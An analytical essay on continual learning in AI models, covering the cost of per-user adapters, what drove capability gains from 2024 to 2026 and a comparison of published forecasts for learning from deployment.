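If each user had a personal model, one user's data and any bad lessons the model learned from it would not reach other users. The way to do this that takes the fewest resources is to give each user an adapter. For a weight matrix W, a rank-16 adapter stores two thin matrices, B and A, and the layer computes Wx + B(Ax) instead of Wx.

The labs do not publish the dimensions of their models, so the following architecture is assumed. If the adapter covers 320 matrices of 8,192 by 8,192, its size is:

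320 × 2 × 8,192 × 16 ≈ 84 million weights

An adapter with 84 million parameters takes up 168 MB at two bytes per parameter. Storing one for each of 1.2 billion users would take about 200 petabytes, while storing 10 KB of text for each user would take 12 terabytes, roughly 17,000 times less.

A large lab could afford the storage, since the disks for one copy would cost about $5 million at an assumed $25 per terabyte. Running the adapters is harder. To produce each token, a chip has to read the model's weights from its memory, which is slow. Providers therefore process many users' requests together and read the weights once for all of them. With adapters, the requests can still share W, but the chip has to read each user's own B and A separately.

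If the whole model has 70 billion weights and takes up 140 GB, the adapters for a batch of 64 users add 10.7 GB to the data read for each token, or about 8%. With 512 users, they add 86 GB, or about 61%. The provider therefore loses much of the benefit of large batches. It also has to fetch each user's adapter from storage when the user arrives, and train new adapters whenever it changes the base model.

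These costs could fall a lot if adapters were smaller or only some customers had them. Amodei's remark about inference referred to replacing a model for everyone, and no lab appears to have publicly given cost as its reason for not offering personal weights.

### Shared, personal and company models

The obstacles combine differently in each of the three designs. The ratings below are judgments, not measurements.

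| Obstacle | One shared model, updated daily | An adapter for each user | A model for one company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear credit | Moderate, because many sessions make up for rare signals | Severe, with perhaps one signal a week | Moderate, because the company can check results |
| Privacy | Severe | Slight | Moderate, because staff may learn one another's secrets |
| Manipulation | Severe, because one attacker could affect everyone | Slight, apart from text planted by others | Moderate |
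| Testing | Severe, though there is only one model to test | Severe, with too many models to test individually | Moderate |
| Serving cost | Slight | Severe | Slight for a large customer |

Serving one shared model to everyone is cheap, but it exposes every user to the same mistakes. A large lab could afford to train such a model daily, since Han and colleagues needed 256 high-end chips for one or two days to train one version of a model with 70 billion weights. Safety and trust are therefore more plausible obstacles than computing power.

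For personal use, storing information as text avoids most of these difficulties. Text costs little, stays with one account, can be deleted and leaves the tested weights unchanged. This is probably why the labs chose it for memory, although they have not said so.

A model trained inside one company looks the most practical. A bank, for example, could let a lab train on its records, and it knows which code passed review and which loans went bad. It would have to keep confidential files, such as personnel records, out of the training data, because any employee might extract them from the model. It would also need people who could test each update, and some of the most useful feedback would arrive late, since a loan can take years to go bad.

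## Where capability gains came from between 2024 and 2026

Frontier labs kept the weights of deployed models fixed, but each new generation was much better than the last. Labs trained some of those models on usage data, but they rarely report how much this helped. Most of the measured gain seems to have come from reinforcement learning in environments that developers built and from more computation per answer. Users seem to have contributed little directly. They may have had more influence on what labs chose to train, but that is much harder to measure.

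### What the Epoch Capabilities Index measures

Models soon reach the top of any single benchmark, which makes progress over several years hard to follow. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, gets around this by combining many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI's *Overview* puts the number at 41. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the score that a model of capability C should get on a benchmark of difficulty D:

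expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model scores 50% when C equals D, and α sets how steeply the score rises from there. Epoch estimates all three numbers from published and in-house results, then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

The first reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, appeared in September 2024. Epoch AI calculates that the best score has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. GPT-6 Astra reached 166 in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That is about 29 points above o1-mini, which was released two years earlier, or nearly 15 points a year.

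A year's progress looks larger on some benchmarks than on others. A model needs a gain of about 13 points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, a set of coloured-grid puzzles, and about 35 points to do the same on WeirdML, a test of machine-learning programming.

The calculation uses only benchmark scores, so it measures the pace of progress but not its cause. It also almost entirely misses the help users get from text memory, because a benchmark run normally starts without any customer's notes or skill files. Epoch AI also warns that developers can optimize for particular benchmarks, which makes some models look more capable than they are.

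### Pretraining and built environments

OpenAI may have made large gains for over a year without new pretraining. Kourabi and Patel (2026) claim in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o. GPT-4o scored 128.8 on Epoch's index in May 2024, and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. If the claim is right, post-training and extra computation per answer added about 21 points in 15 months. However, the claim is an estimate by outside analysts. OpenAI's post-training also included user ratings, so environments built for training do not account for the whole gain.

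Other labs relied more on pretraining. Kourabi and Patel credit it with significant gains at Anthropic, xAI and especially Google. They think Google used less than 5% as much compute to post-train Gemini 2.5 Pro as to pretrain it.

Reinforcement learning needs a steady supply of tasks with results that a program or person can check. In one automated process that Kourabi and Patel describe, developers started with 450,000 pull requests (proposed changes to code) on GitHub. They kept a task only if at least one test failed before the original programmer's fix, every failing test passed after it, and the fix broke nothing else. This left 21,336 tasks. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model. Moonshot can run more than 10,000 environments at once.

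Labs also buy environments, such as working copies of shopping or food-delivery websites. Each copy costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds. For professional work, contractors such as doctors and lawyers write the tasks and the marking schemes. All of this depends on human work but doesn't require records of people using an AI model.

Microsoft has disclosed more about its data than most large developers. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a model pretrained on 30 trillion tokens of web pages, public code, books, papers and news. The list does not include user conversations. Microsoft then trained the model with reinforcement learning for thousands of steps. According to *Microsoft Strikes Out on Its Own*, post-training used more than 5 million questions in science, engineering and mathematics and more than 160,000 in coding.

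Microsoft AI considers the result competitive with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored 152 on Epoch's index. A developer can therefore reach that level with little or no sign of having used user data. But the best model in June 2026 scored 162. Microsoft also has not published its full list of datasets, and its reinforcement learning used human preferences that could have come from users or paid annotators.

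The subjects in which models improved fastest also suggest that built tasks drove progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress sped up on three of four measures when reasoning models arrived. All three rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. The exception was WeirdML, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on conditions like these, though it had only about a year of earlier data for detecting a change. If user feedback had driven progress, improvement should have been more even across subjects, because people ask about a wide range of them.

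### Computation per answer and agent programs

Epoch could not separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of the extra computation reasoning models use on each answer, because labs introduced both within a few months. The two also work together, since a model has to learn to use a long chain of reasoning before more computation per answer helps it much.

Comparing one finished model's scores at different settings gives a rough idea of the effect of computation alone. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 62 at its second-highest setting on a separate index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* gives its score as 65, presumably at the highest setting. If both scores come from the same version of the index, the extra computation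 added three points with no change to the weights.

The program around a model, called a harness, can affect its score even more. Moonshot reported that Kimi K2.5 scored 73.0% on SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of software bugs in several programming languages. When Cursor ran the same model in its own harness, it scored 65.1%. Composer 2, which Cursor built from Kimi K2.5, scored 73.7%, which is 8.6 points above Cursor's result for the original model but only 0.7 points above Moonshot's. A developer who improves the model and the harness together can easily attribute a gain to the wrong one.

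### Composer's live gains and its version gains

Cursor is the only company here that has published both a result from live training and benchmark scores for successive models. The scores below all come from Cursor's own harness.

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 |
| Composer 1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 40.0 |
| Composer 1.5 | 44.2 | 65.9 | 47.9 |
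| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |

Cursor credits Composer 2's gains to both continued pretraining and reinforcement learning in simulation. To test how the two stages were linked, it trained three copies of a smaller model on different amounts of code, then gave each the same reinforcement learning. The copies that predicted code better after the first stage also earned higher rewards after the second. In Composer 2, reinforcement learning raised both the average result and the best of several attempts. This suggests that the model could solve more problems than before and was more reliable on those it could already solve.

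Jackson and colleagues reported that live training of Composer 1.5 raised the share of edits that stay in a codebase by 2.28%. Composer 2 then scored 17.1 points higher than Composer 1.5 on CursorBench. The two figures measure different things, so they can't be used to compare the gain from live training with the gain from the new version.

Suppose one request in ten is as hard as a CursorBench task, users keep the edit whenever the model solves such a request, and Composer 1.5 and Composer 2 do equally well on the other nine. Replacing Composer 1.5 with Composer 2 would then raise the share of edits kept by 0.1 × 17.1, or about 1.7 percentage points. Under these assumptions, live training raised the share about as much as a new version would. But it could have done so by matching users' style, without improving the model's CursorBench score.

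Cursor could put the two gains on one scale by running the same A/B test between Composer 1.5 and Composer 2. It probably already has CursorBench scores for its live-trained checkpoints, and it could publish those too.

Any gains from live training may not have lasted. Cursor started Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, so changes to Composer 1.5's weights did not carry over directly.

### How use guides training indirectly

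People's use of a model can help improve it even if none of their records enter its training data. Cursor built its benchmark, CursorBench, from tasks in its own engineers' sessions. In one, an engineer complained that a job was marked as failed even though its second and third attempts had succeeded. The agent had to compare the code with the system's logs and trace the fault to a build tool. The median task requires changing 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two versions of SWE-bench, and has a much shorter description. Cursor updates the benchmark as people give agents new kinds of work.

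Cursor also chose a mix of reinforcement learning tasks that reflects the most common uses of its product. Composer 2 beat Kimi K2.5 by 25.3 points on CursorBench, 14.4 on Terminal-Bench and 8.6 on SWE-bench Multilingual, so the largest gain was on the benchmark drawn from use of the product. This is only suggestive, because the same gain can be harder to achieve on one benchmark than on another, and Kimi K2.5 had not trained with Cursor's tools. But if the pattern is real, Epoch's index will understate the gains that come from use, because it relies mostly on public benchmarks.

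Larger labs probably do something similar. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI trained GPT-6.2 Astra to follow the templates that professionals supply for slides and spreadsheets, and says the model's writing has less filler. These changes look like responses to users' complaints, although OpenAI's staff could have noticed the same faults. Kourabi and Patel think Google could go much further, because its product managers can see how hundreds of millions of people use Docs and Sheets.

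Labs also use their models to build the next ones. Epoch reported in October 2026 that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents was doubling about every month. Such use may speed up research a great deal, but neither it nor Google's use of AI to develop Gemini is deployment-time learning.

Even a lab with complete records could not split its progress into separate shares for information from users and training environments. Suppose it would gain 10 index points by training on tasks its staff thought up, and 14 by training on the same number of tasks chosen to match users' failures. Without information from users, it would lose 4 points. Without environments, it would lose all 14. These losses add up to 18 points, more than the 14-point gain, because each source makes the other more valuable. It is more useful to estimate how much worse the model would be without information from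 users.

### A lower and an upper reading

The lower estimate is that learning from use contributed almost nothing to the measured gains. Models improved fastest where programs could check their answers, and Composer's gains from live use were small and possibly temporary. Grok 4.5's results also fit this estimate. It was trained on Cursor's records, but scored 153.9 on Epoch's index in July 2026, when the best model scored 162.5. That was 1.8 points above Grok 4.20, released in February, while the trend for the best models rose by more than 5 points over the same period. Grok 4.5 gained more over Grok 4.3 Beta, from April, scoring 4.7 points higher. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of Cursor's records, because the developer also changed other things between the models, and the index can undervalue a model that specializes in code.

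On the upper reading, use accounts for a substantial part of the gains, mainly because labs learn from it what to train. Kourabi and Patel argue that carefully selected user data lets Cursor and Windsurf, another coding tool, train competitive models without a large lab's resources. OpenAI says training on conversations improves ChatGPT. If large labs also build many of their environments in response to users' failures, then without that information they could lose as much as in the example above, 4 points out of 14. No published evidence confirms this or rules it out.

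For direct contributions, the lower reading has better support. Labs have reason to advertise any large benefit from user data, since it would help persuade people to share more, but none has reported a large benefit to general ability. The evidence on indirect contributions is too limited to favour either reading. Even if the upper reading is right, users' failures lead to new abilities mostly through environments that people build, so reinforcement learning in those environments is still the best candidate for the main driver of capability gains since late 2024.

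### An experiment that would settle it

A lab could train four versions of one release from the same pretrained checkpoint, with the same amount of computation. Two would be trained on data that includes user records, and two on data that replaces those records with an equal quantity of bought or generated data. Within each pair, one version would be trained on tasks chosen with knowledge of how people use the product, and the other on tasks chosen without it. Comparing versions with and without user records would measure the direct contribution of use, and comparing the two ways of choosing tasks would measure the indirect contribution. The lab would then test all four on public benchmarks, on recent requests that were not in any version's training data, and with real users.

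A lab would find it difficult to choose tasks without knowing how people use its product, because its staff use the product every day and hear the complaints. It could hire an outside team to choose the tasks without giving that team access to the usage logs.

The lab would do better to compare the four versions task by task than to rely on Epoch's index, which would be too imprecise to measure the result. The index's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, so a difference of one or two points could easily go undetected. Repeating the training would also help, since two runs on the same data can differ by chance.

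Four full-sized training runs would be very expensive, but smaller ones could answer much of the question. Microsoft AI tests new data on a "ladder" of models of increasing size, because the benefit of a new dataset often shrinks as computation grows. It expresses the benefit as an efficiency gain:

efficiency gain = computation needed without the new data / computation needed with it

If a model needs 130 units of computation without user data and 100 with it to reach the same result, the gain is 1.3. A lab that found a gain of 1.3 in small models and 1.05 in large ones could conclude that user data matters little at the frontier. Microsoft AI mostly measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, but user data may matter more for how an agent behaves. The lab should therefore compare the models with and without user data after reinforcement learning, as Cursor did in its experiment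 with three copies.

Labs could much more easily disclose what share of their post-training examples and rewards came from users, and how many environments they built because of something users did. The share of data from users wouldn't show how much of a model's capability came from them, because a few well-chosen examples can matter more than a million ordinary ones. But if a lab reported that it had used no user records to train a model, that would at least rule out a direct contribution from them to that model.

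## Forecasts of when deployment becomes the main source of capability

Forecasts for continual learning range from 2026 to the mid-2030s, but forecasters are not all predicting the same event. Some are predicting when a lab will have a system that gains skills from use and keeps them. Others are predicting when companies will have deployed such systems widely to ordinary customers. A third event would be learning from deployment becoming the largest single source of improvement from one generation of models to the next.

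A method for learning from deployment may start working years before or after labs deploy one. A lab with a working method could hold it back because it costs too much or makes safety testing too hard. A company can also deploy a weak version long before anyone has a good one. Nearly all the published forecasts are for when the method will work, so at best they give the earliest date that deployment could become the main source of capability.

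### Predictions for 2026 and early 2027

Sholto Douglas of Anthropic made the boldest forecast in December 2025: "I also think that probably continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way". He expected this to happen in 2026. gu-log's *Anthropic Researcher's Bold 2026 Prediction* (2026) places the remark on the No Priors podcast but omits "probably", as does Transformer. Douglas was predicting that the method would work, but "satisfying" is vague enough that people could easily disagree about whether it had.

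Traders on a small Manifold market, *Will there by a major breakthrough in LLM continual learning before 2027?*, were less confident, at one point putting the probability at 40%. The rules require a new idea that helps general language models learn from their context, not just a paper claiming a very good result. A model that handled long texts much better could therefore count even if it retained nothing afterwards.

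*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario, describes a fictional lab, OpenBrain, that gradually changes how it trains its models. At first the lab often replaces them with versions trained on additional data. By early 2027 it trains its best model almost continuously by reinforcement learning and updates the weights every day. Later that year it finds a more efficient way to learn from difficult tasks. Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, has described the early stage as "janky" and said that a growing share of the data would come from real work.

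The scenario describes the method working inside one lab. Daily updates alone would not amount to learning from deployment, because a lab could train every day on practice tasks built by its own staff. By June 2025, Kokotajlo had also moved his median date for an intelligence explosion (very rapid progress driven by AI systems that do AI research) from 2027 to 2028.

### Human-like learning on the job

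In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (June 2025), Dwarkesh Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. He saw no obvious way to build such learning into current models, but seven years seemed to him long enough to find one, since OpenAI had released GPT-1 only seven years earlier.

Patel also thinks the chance of AGI in any given year will fall sharply after 2030. Labs have been increasing their training computation more than fourfold a year, and they can't keep this up once they run into limits on chips, electricity and money.

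Kokotajlo replied that he agreed with much of the essay but put 50% on human-like learning by the end of 2028, because AI systems would soon write code better than any person and speed up all other research, including work on human-like learning. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, also leaned towards betting on an earlier date than Patel's. He thought human-like learning might take an innovation on the scale of the one behind reasoning models, and estimated that OpenAI needed only about four months to build the first reasoning model once it knew the idea worked.

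*Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025), published on 2 December 2025, replaced Patel's earlier single date with a sequence. He expected that labs would probably release something they called continual learning in 2026, and that it would be real progress. Human-level learning might then take another 5 to 10 years, or until roughly 2030 to 2035. Patel is also unusual in discussing when continual learning would become the main driver of capability. He expects this only after AGI, when many copies of a model do different jobs and pool what they learn.

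In February 2026, Dario Amodei saw a good chance of continual learning within a year or two. Patel asked when an AI that had worked for him for six months would be as good as a human editor with the same experience. Amodei guessed one to two years, or maybe one to three, and called this "more like a 50/50 thing". The longer range ends in early 2029. He expected the AI to learn the job from records and questions, so his forecast could come true without any change to a model's weights.

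### Karpathy's decade

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, gave one of the longest timelines in an interview that the Dwarkesh Podcast released on 17 October 2025. He said that agents at the time were not intelligent enough, could not handle enough kinds of input, could not use a computer well and did not learn continually. He expected that fixing these problems would take about a decade.

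The ten-year forecast covers the whole list, though people often quote it as a forecast for continual learning alone. Transformer reported that Karpathy thinks the field is only "three or four or five" big papers away from solving continual learning. At one such paper a year, that would take three to five years.

The forecast also has little explicit reasoning behind it. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Zvi Mowshowitz paraphrases Karpathy as saying he has 15 years of experience with predictions and that, on average, this feels like ten years' work. Mowshowitz calls a decade "an eternity", though he finds the forecast less strange if Karpathy means full AGI. Experience of past delays is useful evidence, but outsiders can't check Karpathy's intuition or tell what should change it.

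### What safety researchers expect

The organizers of a series of posts on continual learning surveyed AI safety researchers in 2026. Nine respondents agreed to have their answers published, including staff at METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from AI. Of the seven who estimated the chance of widespread continual learning agents within three years, five put it below 50%, including three who put it below 30%.

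This question was about deployment. One respondent gave 40% but would have given about 65% for working prototypes kept out of wide use by cost, reliability or security. Another expected the wait to be 10 to 15 years.

Respondents were more confident that continual learning would matter eventually. Four of six thought the first transformative AI would more likely than not be a continual learner, and three of them put the chance above 70%. "Transformative" meant able to do the tasks that make up most full-time jobs, or that earn more than half of all wages. The two results are compatible if transformative AI is more than three years away. Neither result measures whether deployment would be the main source of capability, because a transformative system could learn on the job and still get most of its ability from training before release.

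The survey is weak evidence about what experts in general believe. The organizers called it low-effort, every question was optional, and people who agree to answer questions about continual learning may find it more important than their colleagues do. Even if the six respondents had been a random sample, four out of six would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 22% to 96%. Individual answers to the forecasting questions also differed by as much as 70 percentage points.

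The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced AI, lists "continual learning post-deployment" among eight indicators of progress on limitations that developers may need to overcome to reach AGI. It gives no date for when deployment will become the main source of capability. The indicator is useful for judging whether learning from deployment works, but a system could do well on it while most new capability still came from other sources.

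### The forecasts against the record

| Forecast | Event | Record by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Douglas: solved in 2026 | The method works | Text memory has improved, but no frontier lab has shown a flagship model whose weights keep learning from its users |
| Patel: labs release something in 2026 that they call continual learning | Companies deploy an early version | Roughly right, though OpenAI and Anthropic call their products dreaming |
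| Mowshowitz: skills and context are good enough, and clearly so within 2026 | The method works, using text | Labs did choose text, but agents' own skill files have mixed results |
| *AI 2027*: daily weight updates by early 2027 | The method works inside a lab | Cursor updated Composer several times a day, and no larger lab has disclosed doing so |
| Kokotajlo: 50% by the end of 2028 | The method works as well as human learning | Undecided |
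| Amodei: about 50% by early 2029 | An AI matches an experienced editor | Undecided |
| Patel: 50% by 2032 | The method works as well as human learning | Undecided |
| Karpathy: about 2035 | Agents overcome several limitations | Undecided |

Douglas's forecast has a few weeks left, and by a strict standard it looks wrong. Tech.eu's *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* (2 December 2026) described the models that businesses use as needing repeated guidance, like new employees. The article is about a start-up that sells a remedy, but the labs' own documentation supports the description. By a looser standard, Douglas could point to memory that recalls most of what a user has told it, but few people would have called that a solution in 2025, when ChatGPT already had a simpler version.

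Cursor's updates were more frequent than the scenario in *AI 2027* requires, which makes its forecast look less far-fetched. But Cursor measured only small gains, and the scenario is about a lab's best model. Update frequency is therefore a poor measure of progress towards continual learning unless the updates also make the model more capable.

Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, has since revised its wider forecasts. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported in August that the group's timelines had become slightly shorter. It forecasts the arrival of an "automated coder", defined as AI so useful that the leading lab would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The forecast supports an early date for continual learning only if automated coding leads to it quickly.

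A commenter on *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* quotes Kokotajlo as estimating perhaps an 8% chance each year of a breakthrough, such as online learning, that would itself lead to superhuman coders within a year or two. This separate estimate does not rely on automated coding. At that rate, the chance of at least one such breakthrough is about 22% after three years and reaches 50% after a little over eight. The chance for online learning alone would be lower, because the estimate also covers other breakthroughs.

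### Whether automated research would bring the method quickly

The argument for an early date is that AI systems will soon do most AI research and will then solve continual learning as they would any other problem. Patel finds this very implausible. People have worked on learning algorithms for decades, and he doubts that an automated researcher could finish that work when it lacks a learning ability that every child has.

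That objection is weaker than it sounds, because a researcher can design a system that has an ability the researcher lacks. People who play chess badly, for example, have written programs that play it well. A commenter under Patel's essay argued similarly that such agents only have to speed up ordinary research. The commenter suggested that if continual learning is 5 to 15 years away at the present pace, automation might bring it within 1 to 3 years.

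The size of the speed-up is a bigger problem for the argument. Cutting 5 years to 1, or 15 to 3, requires research to go five times as fast. In February 2026, Amodei told Patel that coding models were speeding up work by perhaps 15% to 20%, compared with about 5% six months earlier. A 20% speed-up is far short of fivefold, and ten years of research would still take more than eight. The figure is probably higher now, because labs have since reported that AI does more of their work.

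Amodei mentioned Amdahl's law, which explains why faster coding alone won't be enough. If a share s of the work becomes k times as fast and the rest does not change, the overall speed-up is:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If coding takes up half of research time and becomes ten times as fast, research as a whole becomes only about 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding were instant, research would become five times as fast only if coding had taken up at least 80% of the time. An automated researcher would also have to choose experiments, run them with limited computing power and interpret the results.

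Testing also delays research on continual learning. To find out whether an agent still improves after six months with one editor, researchers have to wait six months or simulate the editor. A lab can replay old records much faster, as Zou did with ten simulated days, but those records do not contain the editor's reactions to clips that only the new agent would propose. Automated research could therefore produce promising methods quickly and still take years to show that they work in real jobs.

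Patel also objects that labs would not spend so much on practice environments if models were about to learn the skills those environments teach on the job. But an environment can pay for itself within months, so a lab would buy one even if it expected continual learning in two years. Building a common skill into the model once also costs less than having every copy learn it separately, as Patel acknowledges.

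### Whether fast progress removes the need

Others think continual learning may come late because labs can make so much progress without it. Amodei expects to get "most of the way there" without it, and in another interview in February 2026 he suggested that leaving it out might be one way to keep AI systems safe. Ryan Greenblatt argued in a 2025 reply to Patel that AI was held back on most useful tasks by something other than an inability to learn on the job, and that labs had easier improvements to make first. Trenton Bricken of Anthropic said that even if AI progress stalled, companies could collect enough data on white-collar tasks to automate them within five years.

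Patel thinks less than a quarter of white-collar jobs would disappear in that case. His best example comes from a dinner with a biologist, whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the table said that image classification was a textbook problem and that developers could easily train a model for it. Patel replies in his December essay that each laboratory prepares its slides differently and has many other small tasks of its own. He argues that a separate training process for each task would cost more than it saved, whereas a new colleague learns them on the job.

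Survey results are consistent with Patel's view. Tech.eu cites a 2026 McKinsey survey of 1,719 executives, in which 80% said AI had made them more productive but only 37%, about the same as a year earlier, said it had added to their organization's earnings. The start-up in the article claims the gap exists because AI lacks unwritten knowledge of how a firm works. Slow reorganization or unreliable models could also explain it, and the survey does not separate these causes.

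Fast progress therefore seems to remove the need for learning from deployment in some fields but not others. It helps most where the knowledge is already written down, as in a codebase, and least where each workplace has its own unwritten practices. The faster models improve through pretraining and environments built for training, the more deployment also has to contribute before it becomes the largest source of capability.

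### How long it would take to catch up

A simple calculation shows how far deployment may have to go. Suppose the best models gain 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, of which learning from deployment supplies 0.5 and everything else supplies 14.5. If everything else stays at 14.5 and the contribution from deployment doubles every T years, the two are equal after:

time = T × log₂(14.5 / 0.5) = T × 4.9

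Counting from December 2026, this takes 2.4 years (until about spring 2029) with a doubling every six months, or 4.9 years (until late 2031) with a doubling every year. In either case, models would then be gaining 29 points a year in total, nearly twice the present rate.

Only the total of 15 is close to a measured figure. The 0.5, the constant 14.5 and both doubling times are assumptions, and nobody has published data that would determine their values. The next table varies the starting contribution while keeping the total at 15.

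| Starting contribution | Doublings needed | Doubling every six months | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points a year | 7.2 | 3.6 years | 7.2 years |
| 0.5 points a year | 4.9 | 2.4 years | 4.9 years |
| 1.5 points a year | 3.2 | 1.6 years | 3.2 years |

The doubling time matters as much as the starting point, and steady doubling may be too optimistic. Patel expects diminishing returns because the first thousand AI consultants would each learn a lot from their work, but the millionth would rarely see anything new. If the contribution grows with the square root of use, raising it 29-fold would take 841 times as much use.

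Growth in other sources would also delay the point at which deployment overtakes them. If they grew by 20% a year while deployment doubled every year, deployment would take 6.6 years to catch up. If both doubled every year, deployment would never catch up.

However, deployment can become the largest single source before it equals all the others combined. If reinforcement learning in built environments supplied 8 of the 14.5 points and no other source supplied more, deployment would need to reach only 8 points, which takes four doublings. The index also gives little weight to skills specific to one company, so it would understate deployment's contribution to them.

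A breakthrough could make deployment's contribution jump instead of doubling steadily. In his reply to Patel, Greenblatt estimates that a person's brain does about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, while labs would soon use 10²⁷ to train one model, or more than 3,000 lifetimes' worth. A method that learned as much per operation as the best people do would therefore make models vastly better almost at once. Greenblatt expects labs to fully automate AI research before they match human learning efficiency, so he does not treat the jump as the likely route.

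### Signs that should move a forecast

The earliest signs will probably come from products for individual companies. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* expects the first uses where a provider can compute updates offline and share them among many users, and suggests that companies might pay for a model trained continually on their code, documents and internal messages. Several start-ups now sell something similar:

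- Inc. Russia describes Trajectory, which lets customers connect an open model to their work software, collect feedback on its answers and retrain it automatically. The legal AI company Harvey uses it to teach models contract analysis.
- Noeri, which announced $110 million in funding in November 2026, changes a company's instructions, skills and tools, and the model's weights "where it pays off". A person approves each change. Its founders include Yejin Choi, who had warned that continual learning could invalidate safety tests.
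- Devotion AI Labs trains a separate model on how an organization works and uses it to improve prompts for a frontier model, whose weights do not change.

Funding shows that investors expect demand, but not that the products learn well. Customer results would be much better evidence, especially comparisons of a retrained model with the newest frontier model given good notes.

Several other observations should bring a forecast forward:

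- A lab compares a model before and after several weeks of live training, with nothing else changed, and the later version solves new problems that the earlier one could not. This would be evidence that the method works.
- A large model goes through thousands of updates on varied work without losing older abilities.
- A flagship model can discuss last week's news with search and stored memory switched off. This would show frequent weight updates, although the lab might be training on news articles and not on use.
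- A frontier lab stops promising fixed weights behind a model name, or persuades many business customers to allow training on their records. Either would make wide deployment more likely.
- Labs spend less on built environments while their models keep improving at the same rate. This would be the best outside evidence that deployment was becoming the main driver.

Others should push it back:

- Models keep gaining about 15 points a year with fixed weights through 2028. Labs would then have little reason to accept the risks of live training.
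- Agents with notes and long context windows pass Patel's six-month editor test. Continual learning would then work through text, but changes to weights would look less necessary.
- Companies that retrain their own models go back to standard ones because each new release beats what they had trained.
- Gains from live training level off as the number of users grows, as Patel expects.
- A model updated from live use leaks one customer's information to another or learns a dangerous habit, and labs or regulators respond by requiring full tests before every update.
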